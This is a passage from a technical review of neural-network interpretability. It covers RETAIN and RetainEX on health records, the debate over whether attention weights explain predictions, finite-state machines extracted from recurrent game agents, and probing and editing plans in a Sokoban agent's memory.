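The second matrix lets the tool raise a code's contribution when a doctor thinks the code counts for too little. Retraining this matrix takes less than a second and leaves the weights unchanged, because they depend only on the first matrix. The contribution formula is exact for this kind of edit. But an edit made for one patient changes the code's column for every patient.

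Kwon and colleagues tested the model on Korean health-insurance records. The model used up to six months of visits to predict whether a patient would receive a first diagnosis of heart failure (63,030 patients) or cataract (117,612 patients) later in the year. There were ten comparison patients for every case. Average precision (AP) is higher when a model ranks true cases nearer the top of its list.

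| Model | Heart failure: AUC | AP | Seconds per epoch | Cataract: AUC | AP | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | 0.906 | 0.694 | 997 | 0.953 | 0.834 | 2,367 |
| RETAIN | 0.905 | 0.729 | 1,114 | 0.959 | 0.835 | 2,700 |
| RetainEX without time data | 0.946 | 0.769 | 1,143 | 0.975 | 0.870 | 2,619 |
| RetainEX | 0.954 | 0.818 | 1,148 | 0.975 | 0.878 | 2,632 |

RetainEX had a higher AUC than the ordinary GRU on both diseases, by 0.048 and 0.022. The only score in the table on which a readable model trailed the GRU was RETAIN's AUC for heart failure, which was 0.001 lower. RetainEX was slower to train, taking 15% longer per epoch than the GRU on heart failure and 11% longer on cataract. These figures contradict the statement by Jaunet and colleagues that the alteration reduces performance, at least for the two tasks that Kwon and colleagues measured.

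The statement may come from the discussion in the same paper. Kwon and colleagues write that their approach forces the network to learn its representations "at the expense of computational freedom", and that designers must understand the trade-off between interpretability and performance. This is an argument about what a constraint might do, and the results in their table don't support it. They also mention that RETAIN failed on another task, predicting the main illness at a patient's next visit, where it did no better than guessing the patient's most frequent diagnosis. They report no results for an ordinary recurrent network on that task, so the failure might be due to the task rather than the constraint.

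The table also doesn't show that interpretability raised the scores. RetainEX had time data that the GRU lacked, and it read the record in both directions. Choi and colleagues had already found that adding dates to the original RETAIN raised its AUC by 0.003 without further tuning. Kwon and colleagues credit the second embedding matrix for the gap between RETAIN and the version of RetainEX without time data, because they say the settings were otherwise identical. But they also describe a change in reading direction, so the table can't separate the two causes. A fair baseline would be a bidirectional GRU with the same time data, trained several times. The table has no such model and no error bars.

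The GRU and the original RETAIN are the closest to a matched comparison. The AUC differences of −0.001 and +0.006 suggest that the readable structure reduced performance little or not at all here, but without a measure of spread, we can't conclude more than that.

Reading in both directions also makes the model harder to interpret, which the scores don't measure. When the recurrent networks in the original RETAIN compute a visit's numbers, they have processed only that visit and later ones. An earlier visit can affect a later visit's weight only because the visit weights must sum to 1. In RetainEX, every weight can depend directly on the entire record. If the second direction raised the scores, it did so by enlarging the part of the computation that the contribution formula leaves out.

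Kwon and colleagues checked the contributions mainly against medical knowledge. The codes that contributed most to predictions of heart failure included high blood pressure and ischaemic heart disease, which are known risk factors. This agreement makes the contributions plausible, but they may still not reflect how the network made its predictions.

The case study has a similar weakness. A fictitious analyst finds a real patient with heart failure whose risk the model had put at only 0.076. She deletes his injuries and related drugs from the record, moves the visits closer together, and instructs the tool to raise the contributions of four codes, after which the predicted risk rises to 0.600. This shows that users can push the model towards an answer they already know. Kwon and colleagues also report that after experts corrected one or two patients, the average predicted risk in a test dataset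 rose from 0.812 to 0.814, and they call this better overall performance. But a higher predicted risk is better only for patients who become ill. The AUC before and after the correction would have shown whether performance improved.

Two medical experts were less enthusiastic about the detail. One pointed out that clinicians must check every contribution score, which could add to their work instead of helping them decide. Both preferred a tool that highlights a few points and provides explanations on request.

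### Whether attention weights explain a prediction

The usefulness of RETAIN depends on the idea that attention makes a model interpretable. Jain and Wallace (2019) challenged this idea in *Attention is not Explanation*, three years after RETAIN was published, and listed the RETAIN paper among works that make this claim. They argued that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of importance, and very different weights should change the prediction. They tested this mostly on LSTMs that read text in both directions.

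To test the first requirement, Jain and Wallace compared the attention weights with gradients and with the change in output after deleting each word. They used Kendall's τ, which is 0 when two rankings are unrelated and 1 when they agree completely. For the LSTMs, the average agreement with gradients ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 across the datasets. With a simple encoder that treats each word separately in place of the LSTM, it ranged from 0.48 to 0.84. They suspect the LSTMs' agreement is low because all words can influence each hidden state, while the heat map presents each weight as belonging to one word.

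For the second requirement, they shuffled the attention weights of trained models, which often barely changed the output. They then searched for attention weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but left the prediction almost the same. In one negative film review, the model had put much of its attention on "waste", but it gave the same prediction when the researchers moved the attention to other words, including "was".

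Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the first set of experiments convincing but not the second, in which Jain and Wallace detached the attention weights from the network that computes them and chose new ones separately for each text. An average film review in the dataset has 179 tokens, and there are many ways to combine 179 numbers into one prediction. The existence of such alternatives does not show that any trained model would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter add that attention may offer one explanation among several.

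They proposed their own tests. In one, they trained a model with equal weights on all words. This hardly lowered the score on two news datasets (from 0.964 to 0.960 and from 0.942 to 0.934), so attention could explain little on those datasets. On a task of detecting diabetes from hospital notes, the score fell from 0.775 to 0.706. In another test, they transferred the LSTM's attention weights to a simpler network that processes each word separately. On the diabetes task, this network scored 0.404 with equal weights, 0.699 with weights it learned itself and 0.753 with the LSTM's weights.

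Wiegreffe and Pinter also trained complete models to give similar predictions with different attention. These alternatives were less extreme than the ones Jain and Wallace had found, and on three of four datasets their weights guided the simple network much less well than the original weights did. On the fourth, an anaemia dataset, they did just as well (0.932 against 0.931), so even by this test two different sets of weights can sometimes be equally good.

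Later work has not settled the matter, partly because the studies address different questions. *Attention cannot be an Explanation* (2022) based its conclusion on experiments testing whether attention helps people understand a model, which meas ​ure usefulness rather than faithfulness. *Order in the Court* (2021) lists several proposed repairs, such as sparser weights, and mentions the objection that there is little reason to worry about attention when saliency methods already measure importance. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) notes that both sides in 2019 relied mainly on experiments, and cites work arguing that the answer depends heavily on the task.

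The complaint about mixed hidden states mostly doesn't apply to RETAIN, because each visit's embedding depends only on that visit. RETAIN resembles the simple encoder that did well in Jain and Wallace's tests in this respect. But it computes its attention weights with recurrent networks, so the simple encoder's good results may not carry over.

A visit's weight alone can misstate its influence on the score. If the anticoagulant in the invented example had contributed −1.6 instead of −0.4, the second visit would have added nothing to the score but kept its weight of 0.8. Choi and colleagues describe picking out influential visits by the largest $\alpha$ as straightforward, but using the full contributions avoids this error.

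Deleting a code and rerunning the whole model would test those contributions, because the attention weights could then change. Choi and colleagues did something similar for one patient by adding drugs, but one patient can't show how often the formula gets the size or even the direction of an effect wrong. Agreement with gradients computed as Jain and Wallace did wouldn't be evidence for the contributions, because they held the attention weights fixed, and under that condition the gradient of RETAIN's score is the contribution coefficient by definition.

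De Bois and colleagues infer from the contributions that, when forecasting glucose, RETAIN does not use values more than an hour old. This inference has the same gap. Their version reads forwards in time, so older values enter the hidden states that determine the weights of recent ones. An old value could therefore alter the forecast even if its direct contribution were zero. Replacing the older values with those of another patient would show whether they affect the forecast.

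RETAIN probably passes the equal-weights test, at least on heart failure. If $\alpha$ were equal for all visits and $\beta$ never changed, the score would be a weighted sum of how often each code occurs, which is close to the logistic regression that Choi and colleagues compared it with. The logistic regression reached an AUC of 0.79, and RETAIN reached 0.87. Most of the difference must then come from the changing weights, which two unreadable recurrent networks compute.

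## Turning a trained agent's memory into a finite-state machine

RETAIN left the hidden states of its recurrent networks unreadable. In another approach, researchers train the agent without constraints, then replace its hidden state with one of a limited number of states, so that people can draw the memory as a diagram of circles and arrows. For several Atari games the diagrams were small enough to study by hand, but some of the first conclusions drawn from them were misleading.

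### Moore machines

A Moore machine has a finite set of states, one of which is the initial state, and a finite set of observation symbols. A transition rule $\hat\delta$ gives the next state for each combination of state and symbol, and a policy $\hat\pi$ attaches an action to each state:

$$\hat h_t = \hat\delta(\hat h_{t-1}, \hat o_t), \qquad a_t = \hat\pi(\hat h_t).$$

This invented three-state machine could control a simplified version of the Doom agent, which has to collect the green armour before the red:

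| State | Action | Next state if nothing new | Next state if red armour ahead | Next state if green armour collected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searching | Forward | Searching | Avoiding | Equipped |
| Avoiding | Turn left | Searching | Avoiding | Equipped |
| Equipped | Forward | Equipped | Equipped | Equipped |

When red armour comes into view, the machine turns away if it is in the "Searching" state and walks on if it is in the "Equipped" state. The two states have the same action, but they are different memories because the same symbol leads to different actions later.

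Minimisation is a standard procedure that merges states if they lead to the same actions whatever the agent observes from then on. Suppose the machine had a fourth state, "Equipped, wall on the left", in which the agent also walked forward, and that this state always led to itself or to "Equipped". Minimisation would merge it with "Equipped", and the diagram would no longer show the wall.

In a Moore machine, the state alone determines the action, so even a policy without memory needs one state for each action it uses. The transitions show that such a policy has no memory, because each symbol leads to the same next state whatever the current state is.

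### Quantised bottleneck insertion

Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018), in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, converted trained recurrent networks into Moore machines in six steps:

1. Train the agent as usual, let it play, and record its hidden states and the features it computes from each observation. For Atari, the researchers added random actions so that the recordings covered more situations.
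2. Train two autoencoders, one on the hidden states and one on the features. An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input into a code and reconstructs the input from that code. Here every element of the code must be −1, 0 or 1.
3. Insert both autoencoders into the agent's network, so that the hidden state and the features pass through these codes on their way to the recurrent layer.
4. If the score drops, fine-tune the altered network to reproduce the original's action probabilities on the recorded games.
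5. Let the altered network play, and record each transition from one code to the next in a table. Each distinct memory code becomes a state and each distinct feature code a symbol.
6. Minimise the machine, and merge symbols that always have the same effect.

With encoder $E$ and decoder $D$, each autoencoder computes

$$b(x) = D(\text{quantize}(E(x))).$$

Rounding hinders training because its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Koul and colleagues used the straight-through method, which computes gradients as if the rounding were absent. A network with an ordinary tanh rarely learns to output 0, so they gave the encoder's last layer the activation function $\phi(x) = 1.5\tanh(x) + 0.5\tanh(-3x)$, which is flat around zero.

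A memory code of 64 elements could take about $3.4 \times 10^{30}$ values, but in Pong the altered network used only 380. The researchers also tried to train networks with discrete memory from the start, which would have made them interpretable by design, but could not get high-performing Atari agents that way.

### Tests with known answers

In the first test environment, Mode Counter, the world is always in one of four hidden modes, and the agent must choose the matching action at every step. It has three versions:

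- Amnesia: each observation reveals the current mode, so memory is unnecessary.
- Blind: observations reveal nothing, and the agent has to count its way through a fixed sequence of modes.
- Tracker: observations reveal the mode only at certain moments, so the agent needs both memory and observations.

Koul and colleagues converted one network per version four times, each time with a different combination of code lengths. Eleven of the twelve conversions produced the smallest correct machine. The machine for Blind had a single observation symbol, and in the machine for Amnesia each symbol led to the same next state whatever the current state. The twelfth conversion, of Tracker with the shortest codes, reached 98% accuracy and had 50 states instead of 10.

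The second test used seven small languages of binary strings, with the actions "accept" and "reject". With the longer code, the method recovered the known minimal machine for six of them. A machine that was far too large was a sign of a faulty copy. For one of the six, the language of strings with an even number of 0s and an even number of 1s, the shorter code gave a machine with 115 states and 96% accuracy, while the longer code gave the correct machine with 4 states. The seventh network had not learned its language perfectly, and its machine had 11 or 12 states where 3 suffice.

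These tests show that the method can recover the right behaviour from a network that has learned it. They provide less evidence about how the hidden state is organised, because minimisation discards every distinction that does not affect the actions.

### Six Atari games

The Atari agents had a GRU with 32 hidden units. The table gives the results for a 64-element memory code and a 100-element feature code.

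| Game | Original score | After insertion | After fine-tuning | States / symbols recorded | States / symbols after minimisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | 20 | 21 | 380 / 374 | 4 / 12 |
| Freeway | 21 | 21 | not needed | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 |
| Bowling | 60 | 60 | not needed | 49 / 1 | 33 / 1 |
| Boxing | 100 | 94 | 100 | 1,173 / 1,167 | 13 / 79 |
| Breakout | 773 | 32 | 423 | 1,898 / 1,874 | 8 / 30 |
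| Space Invaders | 1,820 | 520 | 1,335 | 1,495 / 1,502 | 8 / 29 |

Over all combinations of code lengths, even the best copy still scored 45% below the original agent in Breakout and 21% below it in Space Invaders. Koul and colleagues traced the losses to rare moments that the autoencoders reconstructed badly. In Breakout, the player has to press the fire button to continue after clearing the first board, but the copy did not press it and the game timed out.

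The other three combinations of code lengths in Pong gave machines with 3 states. Koul and colleagues examined one with 10 symbols, found that each symbol led to the same state regardless of the current state, and concluded that the policy needs no memory. The four-state machine doesn't fit this description exactly, because a memoryless policy with three actions needs only three states.

The machines for Freeway and Bowling had only one observation symbol, so they ignored the image and followed a fixed sequence of actions, which is called an open-loop policy. The Freeway agent always moved up, so it needed no memory either. The Bowling agent played an opening sequence and then repeated a loop, which would be hard to notice by watching the game. Koul and colleagues thought the agents for Boxing, Breakout and Space Invaders used both memory and observations.

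### What minimisation hides

In *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2021), two of whom had helped invent the method, criticise how people read the minimised machines. They point out that minimisation preserves a machine's logic without regard to what its states mean to people. In one minimised Pong machine, four frames from visibly different situations led to the same state.

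The number of branches can also be misleading. Before minimisation, one machine extracted from a Boxing agent had 1,274 states and no decision points, which are states where the next state depends on the observation. After minimisation it had 19 states, all of them decision points. A reader of the smaller diagram would conclude that the agent constantly reacts to its opponent, although the larger one shows a fixed sequence.

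A likely reason is that the transition table is mostly blank. It contains only the combinations of state and symbol that occurred, and minimisation can fill in the rest in whatever way makes the machine smallest. For example, a game might always run through the same six steps, with a different image at each step and the actions up, up, down, up, down, down. The recorded machine would be a chain of six states. Minimisation can reduce these to two, "up" and "down", by making each image always lead to the state with the right action. The smaller machine appears to have no memory and to depend entirely on the image, but a network that ignored the images and only counted steps would have produced the same recording.

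Pong seems to be such a case. One of the Pong machines in the critique had 383 states, 369 symbols and no decision points, and minimisation reduced it to 3 states, all of them decision points. When nearly every frame has its own symbol, a table from frames to actions can reproduce the game, and so can a fixed list of actions. The table needs fewer states, so minimisation favours it. A minimal machine without memory is therefore weak evidence that the original network didn't use memory. Erasing the network's previous hidden state at every step and checking whether it still wins would test this directly.

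### Reductions that keep the decisions visible

Danesh and colleagues started from the unminimised machine and simplified only the drawing. They replaced unbranched runs of states with single arrows, unrolled loops the agent went through only once, merged parallel arrows, and marked the periods at the start and end of a game when actions have no effect. The machine's behaviour stays the same, and its decision points remain visible.

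To find out what a decision depends on, they compared two observations that lead to different branches. They adapted integrated gradients, a method that divides the difference between two outputs of a network among its inputs. For observations $o_1$ and $o_2$ and one element $f$ of the feature code before rounding, each pixel $i$ receives a share $S_i$ such that

$$\sum_i S_i(o_1, o_2) = f(o_1) - f(o_2).$$

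In Pong, one decision point remained after the simplifications. The agent reached it once per round and then entered one of three loops. The frames that led to different loops were almost identical, and the map highlighted the ball and the tips of the paddles. The agent's choice of loop depended on a very slight difference in the ball's starting position between even and odd rounds.

Danesh and colleagues used a method they call functional pruning to check whether each branch matters. They removed branches one at a time, starting with the least used, and sent the machine down the most frequent branch whenever it would have taken a removed one. If the score fell by more than a set tolerance, they restored the branch. In Pong only one loop remained and the score was still 21, although a person looking at the unpruned map might think the agent was aiming.

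Removing every decision point in this way did not lower the score of any of the seven Atari agents. One of the Space Invaders machines had started with 102 decision points. The Ms. Pac-Man score rose from 3,060 to 3,080 with one pair of code lengths. The researchers repeated the analysis with agents trained by another algorithm, R2D2, and again no decision points remained. The R2D2 agents scored far higher on four of the seven games.

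Pruning shows that the observations were unnecessary for the score, but it does not show that the agents ignored them. Before pruning, most of the machines branched on observations. Because the games were deterministic, with the same actions always giving the same result, a fixed list of actions could replay any winning game. Danesh and colleagues accept this but reply that a trained network need not have learned such a list. Their result suggests that the agents had memorised a few successful sequences and used details of the image to choose among them arbitrarily.

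The results differed when starting conditions were random. In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, two decision points remained and the score stayed at 500. At one of them, the machine switched from pushing left to pushing right when the pole's velocity exceeded a threshold, which is a sensible strategy. In Lunar Lander, where the agent lands a spacecraft, 230 of 249 decision points remained with the longer codes, and the researchers could explain only some of them.

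Minimisation also reduced the score in Lunar Lander, from 204.9 to 147, while pruning reduced it only to 197.3. An equivalent machine would not lose 28% of its score. The blanks in the table probably explain this loss too, because a game with random variation keeps producing combinations that are missing from the recording.

### How closely the copy matches the original

The diagram describes the altered copy, and each step of the conversion can make that copy differ from the original policy.

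| Step | Basis for accepting the result | What may still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion and fine-tuning | Score, and action probabilities in recorded games | Behaviour in rare or new situations |
| Recording transitions | Score | Combinations that did not occur |
| Minimisation | Logical equivalence on the recorded transitions | The meaning of states, and behaviour where the table was blank |
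| Functional pruning | Score | The action after any removed branch |

In Breakout, the original continued after the first board and the copy did not, so the copy's machine cannot be used to explain how the original plays the second board. In Pong, where 21 is the maximum score, two agents could choose different actions at many steps and still win every point. A better comparison would count how often the original and the copy choose the same action in the same situation, including situations new to both. Decision trees distilled from policies may also behave differently from the original, as may dictionaries fitted to language models when they reconstruct imperfectly.

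Two agents can agree on every test and still differ on longer inputs. In *Differentiable Exact Learning*, Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026) studied small agents that read and write symbols on an unlimited grid, for example to add two numbers. They proved that no algorithm can take any two such agents and compute an input length such that, if the agents agree on all inputs up to that length, they agree on all inputs. They also built a 14-state controller for binary addition that makes every correct move for numbers of up to three digits but stops too early on longer ones. The correct controller they wrote has 11 states.

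Papazov and colleagues then extracted machines from trained networks and proved that the machines were correct for inputs of any length. One of their methods, also described in *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (2025), merges hidden states that are within a small distance of each other. A language model, GPT-6 Astra, generated the proofs, and the researchers verified them. But a proof about the extracted machine applies to the network only if no further run would change the machine. In one example the machine stopped changing after 23 sampled runs, which supports this assumption without proving it. The networks were tiny. One that learned to simulate arbitrary Turing machines, a standard model of a general computer, had 4,335 parameters.

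### Larger problems and larger agents

In *A²*, an early extension of bottleneck insertion, Lu and Liu (2019) studied an underwater platform that tries to hold its position against disturbances stronger than its thrusters. They kept only the states that the agent visited under many different disturbances. In about 70% of test episodes, the agent cycled among some of these states, each of which corresponded to full thrust. This cycling resembles the switching controllers that engineers design for such systems. But the selection left out anything specific to a few disturbances, and Lu and Liu write that they still cannot fully understand the network.

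Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, extracted controllers from recurrent policies for environments with up to 520,000 states. They name three weaknesses of quantised bottlenecks: the number of possible memory states grows exponentially with the length of the code, the method does not support random memory updates, and the straight-through gradients are biased. They instead trained a second network, with its memory limited to a chosen number of nodes, to imitate the policy.

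With three memory nodes, the controller often performed almost as well as the original policy. In the largest environment, which involves drones, the probability of reaching the target was 0.61 for the original policy and 0.58 for the controller. In an evasion task, it was 0.85 for the policy and 0.84 for the controller. A model checker, a program that analyses every possible course of events, can compute the controller's performance exactly. This exact result applies only to the controller, and the original network's performance is still estimated from simulations.

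A controller with only three memory nodes can still be hard to read because, unlike a Moore machine, it chooses each action from both the memory node and the current observation. The evasion task has about 158,000 observations, so a complete table for three nodes has about 474,000 rows. Hudák and colleagues also treat the original policy as a black box, so the nodes need not correspond to anything in its hidden state. *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples* (2024) has the same limitation, because its method builds a machine from a network's outputs on chosen inputs.

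Extraction became harder when one controller had to work in many variants of an environment. In an obstacle-avoidance task with 7,056 variants, the performance gap between policy and controller widened as the policy improved. When the researchers gave the imitating network an ordinary continuous memory, it performed about as well as the original policy, so the limit on memory caused the loss in this case.

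For language-model agents, researchers have built finite-state machines from recorded actions instead of internal memory. In *Automata from Agent Traces*, Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026) obtained machines of 7 to 43 states for twelve datasets from agents that repair software, browse websites or serve customers. By design, each state records only the agent's last activity, such as "search" or "edit", so the number of states is the number of activities plus one. The machines are useful for monitoring, and features based on their states predicted failure with an AUC of up to 0.94. But a single machine built from the runs of four language models could replay each model's runs perfectly, which suggests that it describes the tools and tasks more than any model's memory. Cho and colleagues say that they do not recover the automaton that generated the behaviour.

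*Taxi* (2026) presents similar diagrams for four language-model agents, with up to 29 kinds of behaviour. Knowing the current behaviour reduced uncertainty about the next one from about 4.2 to 3.3 bits. Also knowing the previous behaviour hardly helped, reducing uncertainty by at most another 0.02 bits. The agents may still depend heavily on memory, because a label such as "search" omits what the agent was looking for and what it had already found.

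## Finding plans in the memory of a Sokoban agent

Finite-state machines often describe an agent's actions more reliably than they describe its memory. Researchers have explained more of the memory of an agent that plays the puzzle game Sokoban. They decoded its future moves from its hidden state, changed those moves by editing the hidden state, and traced much of the process to individual weights. They analyzed the agent after its designers had trained it for score alone, so making its memory readable did not reduce its performance.

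### The puzzle and the agent

In Sokoban, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a walled grid. The player can't pull boxes, so one push into a corner can make a level unsolvable. The whole board is visible and every move has a predictable result, so a Sokoban agent, unlike the Doom agent, could in principle work out each move from the current image alone. Memory still helps because the agent can store the results of earlier computation instead of starting again at every step.

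*An investigation of model-free planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) introduced an agent called DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM). The agent is model-free, meaning it has no built-in component for predicting the effects of its actions. Its design was kept general, so it had to learn to plan through ordinary reinforcement learning.

A ConvLSTM is an LSTM whose memory is laid out as a grid. The version that later researchers analysed has three such layers, each storing 32 numbers for every square of the board. The values of one of these numbers across all squares form a channel, which people can view as a map. Each layer updates a square mainly from the values at that square and its eight neighbours, using the same weights everywhere. The agent runs all three layers three times before each move, and each run is called a tick.

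The first hint of planning was that the agent solved more levels when given extra time before its first move. Researchers can hold the agent still at the start of a level and show it the same image repeatedly while its memory keeps updating. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) reports that six of these "thinking steps" raised the success rate by 4.7%. The repeated image adds no new information, so the gain must come from further processing. In levels that the agent solved only with thinking steps, it pushed its first box onto a target about four steps too early when it played without them.

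Extra ticks might help even if the agent isn't planning, because information mostly travels one square per update and more updates let distant parts of the board influence each other. To show that the agent was planning, researchers had to find a plan in its memory.

### Decoding the plan

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. They guessed that a DRC agent would store two facts about each square:

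- whether the agent will step onto the square later and, if so, from which direction it will next arrive;
- whether a box will leave the square later and, if so, in which direction the next one will go.

Each fact has five possible values: the four directions and "never". The correct values come from the rest of the recorded game, so a probe has to predict what the agent will do rather than describe the current board.

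The smaller of their linear probes received the 32 numbers for one square in one layer and had only 160 weights. The larger received the numbers for a patch of nine squares and had 1,440 weights. The researchers trained the probes on 3,000 games and tested them on 1,000 others. Most squares have the value "never", which makes plain accuracy misleading. If 90% of squares had that value, a probe that always predicted "never" would be 90% accurate. The researchers used the macro F1 score, which measures misses and false alarms for each value separately and averages the five results. In the same example, the probe that always predicted "never" would have a macro F1 score of about 0.19.

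A probe might compute the agent's route itself from the positions of boxes and walls, so Bush and colleagues trained the same kinds of probe on the raw board for comparison. The probes trained on the memory did far better. Widening the input from one square to nine helped the raw-board probes considerably but barely helped the memory probes, so the memory stores information about what will happen on each square at the corresponding position in its grid.

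This baseline does not rule out an effect of the architecture, since any convolutional network, even an untrained one, mixes information from neighbouring squares and might make probing easier. Saved copies of the agent from the first 50 million steps of training help to rule this out. Copies with higher probe scores also tended to solve more additional levels when given thinking steps. If the architecture alone explained the probe scores, they should have been high from the start of training.

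To see how the plan forms, the researchers held the agent still for five steps, or 15 ticks, in 1,000 games. The probe scores rose over these ticks, meaning the memory came to match the agent's later moves more closely. In pictures of the decoded plans, routes grew forward from boxes and backward from targets, several at a time. Some routes disappeared when they led through a corridor where the agent couldn't get behind the box. When the plan sent two boxes to one target, one box often switched to another target.

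Routes also formed on boards with five or six boxes, and even on boards with the agent removed, although on some of those the completed plan later vanished for no known reason. These pictures are the study's main evidence that the agent evaluates its plans, and they come from levels the researchers built to make the process visible. A bad route might fade because a stronger one suppresses it, without the agent predicting where it leads. Evaluation therefore had the weakest support of the three requirements for planning at this stage.

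### Editing the plan

Bush and colleagues next wrote plans into the memory. An LSTM keeps two sets of numbers, a hidden state and a cell state, and they edited the cell state $g$. For a square at position $(x,y)$ and a value $k$, such as "never" or "right", they added the probe's weight vector for that value:

$$g'_{x,y} = g_{x,y} + w_k.$$

The researchers built levels with a short and a long route. In half of them the agent had to choose its own path to the boxes, and in the other half it had to choose a path for one box. They wrote "never" into the agent's memory for squares of the short route at every step, and wrote the direction of the long route for a single square until the agent or box had left in that direction. They counted an edit as successful only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they added random vectors of similar size.

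| Layer edited | Agent's path: probe vectors | Agent's path: random vectors | Box's path: probe vectors | Box's path: random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random edits succeeded about 30% of the time in five of the six conditions, with standard deviations of up to 38 points. They may succeed because only two routes are available, so an edit that merely disrupts the short one can send the agent down the other. The best evidence is therefore the gap between the columns, which is largest for the box's path in the third layer. The 200 levels of each type were reflections and rotations of only 25 designs.

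In the examples that Bush and colleagues show, the agent's own computation extended the edit into a new plan. They had written only one step of the long route, yet a few moves later the probe decoded much of the rest, which the success rates alone would not show.

### Harder levels and a stricter edit

Taufeeque and colleagues objected that handmade levels are too easy a test. In the same 2024 study, they trained similar probes on a DRC agent of their own and edited its memory in the hard levels of a standard collection. Their edit makes the smallest change to the memory $h$ that raises the probe's output to a chosen level $\alpha$:

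$$h' = h + \frac{p}{\lVert p \rVert^2}\,\max(0,\ \alpha - p \cdot h),$$

where $p$ is the probe's weight vector. They also set the outputs for the competing directions to zero. The table shows how often the agent's behaviour changed as intended. The "best case" counts a success if any of the alternatives they tried in a situation worked. The last column is arithmetic, and gives the rate that three independent attempts would produce if each succeeded at the average rate.

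| Quantity decoded | F1 score | Average success of edits | Best case | Three independent attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of a box | 86.4% | 49.3% | 82.5% | 87.0% |
| Direction of the agent | 72.3% | 7.1% | 20.7% | 19.8% |
| Which box comes next | 74.2% | 5.5% | 15.1% | 15.6% |
| Which target comes next | 54.3% | 4.6% | 13.2% | 13.2% |

Taufeeque and colleagues introduced the best case because some edits fail for a good reason, such as when the new direction would trap a box against a wall. But the best-case figures are close to what three tries would give anyway, so the average column is a better measure of how much control an edit gives.

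Edits based on a probe could fail even when the probe scored fairly well. The probe for the next box scored well above zero and slightly higher than the probe for the agent's direction, but edits based on either probe rarely had any effect.

The 7.1% for the agent's direction seems to conflict with the 90% or more that Bush and colleagues achieved when they edited the agent's path. One difference is that they altered several squares at every step, while Taufeeque and colleagues altered only the current square. The difference in levels probably matters too. Taufeeque and colleagues later explained that the agent's own path affects its behaviour mainly when it isn't pushing a box. In the handmade levels, the agent had to walk to the boxes first, so its own path affected what it did. On hard levels, many of the edits must have been made while it was pushing.

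Researchers also used the decoded plan to explain why the agent sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box. To a person watching only the game, this would look like a mistake, because every step lowers the agent's reward. When a detour began, the F1 score for box directions was 51%, compared with 68% at similar moments without a detour. The plan then grew by 2.03 squares per step instead of the usual 1.37. Giving the agent six thinking steps at the start of a level removed about 75% of the early detours. When the researchers replaced each detour with the same number of thinking steps, the agent followed its original path for at least the next 30 steps in at least 60% of levels. The detours apparently gave the agent time to compute.

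### Channels that hold the path

Probes combine many numbers to find a plan, but Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) later found in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* that a single channel is often enough. They inspected all 96 of the network's channels by hand, 32 in each layer. They also had to correct for a shift of a square or two between many of the channels and the board.

| Group | Channels | What the channels mark | Success of edits |
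|---|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 20 | Squares that a box will leave in a given direction | 86.3% |
| Agent movement | 10 | Squares that the agent will leave in a given direction | 53.2% |
| Combined path | 29 | Paths in more than one direction | |
| Next action, at the agent's square | 4 | The coming move | 98.9% |
| Next action, across the board | 4 | The coming move | 99.7% |
| Objects | 8 | Mostly targets, some boxes or the agent | |
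| Unlabelled | 21 | Unknown | |

The near-perfect scores for the next-action channels are weak evidence of planning, because those channels feed directly into the final choice of move. The 86.3% score for box movement is more informative. It counts a success when an edit produces any of the possible alternative moves, so it should be compared with the earlier probe's best-case score of 82.5%. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that probes also pick up channels that merely correlate with the plan. The gap of less than four points for boxes is weak support for that claim, especially as the two tests seem to have used levels of different difficulty. The gap is much larger for the agent's own movement, where the probe reached only 20.7%.

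The researchers call the first three groups path channels. To test whether these channels carry the plan from one step to the next, they erased the stored values of chosen channels and let the network recompute them from the observation and the other channels. Erasing the 59 path channels lowered the number of solved levels by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 lowered it by 10.5%. Because erasing more channels could do more damage regardless of what they store, the researchers also erased 37 randomly chosen path channels, which still lowered the number by 41.3%. The Doom experiment did not include this kind of ablation.

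Some channels hold moves up to about 10 steps ahead, and others hold later ones. Suppose one box must move right across a square and a second box must later move down across it. At first, the short-term "right" channel is active at that square and a long-term channel stores "down". After the first box passes, the signal moves from the long-term channel to the short-term "down" channel.

### How the weights extend a path

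Because a path is directly visible in the channels, Taufeeque and colleagues could use the weights between channels to see how it grows. The weights that process the image first activate a few squares next to boxes and targets. Other weights then copy activity from each square to the next one in the channel's direction. These weights encode part of the game's rules, since a box pushed to the right moves to the next square and the following push must start there. Mirror-image weights extend paths backwards from targets. Weaker weights pass activity from one direction's channel to another's, which lets the path turn a corner.

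An invented corridor shows the principle. Let $e(x)$ be 1 at the box and 0 elsewhere, and let the "right" channel update as

$$h_{\text{new}}(x) = e(x) + 0.8\,h_{\text{old}}(x-1).$$

Starting from zeros, the first four squares hold (1, 0, 0, 0) after one update, (1, 0.8, 0, 0) after two and (1, 0.8, 0.64, 0.51) after four. The path grows by one square per update and weakens with distance from the box. Its strength ten squares away never exceeds about 0.11.

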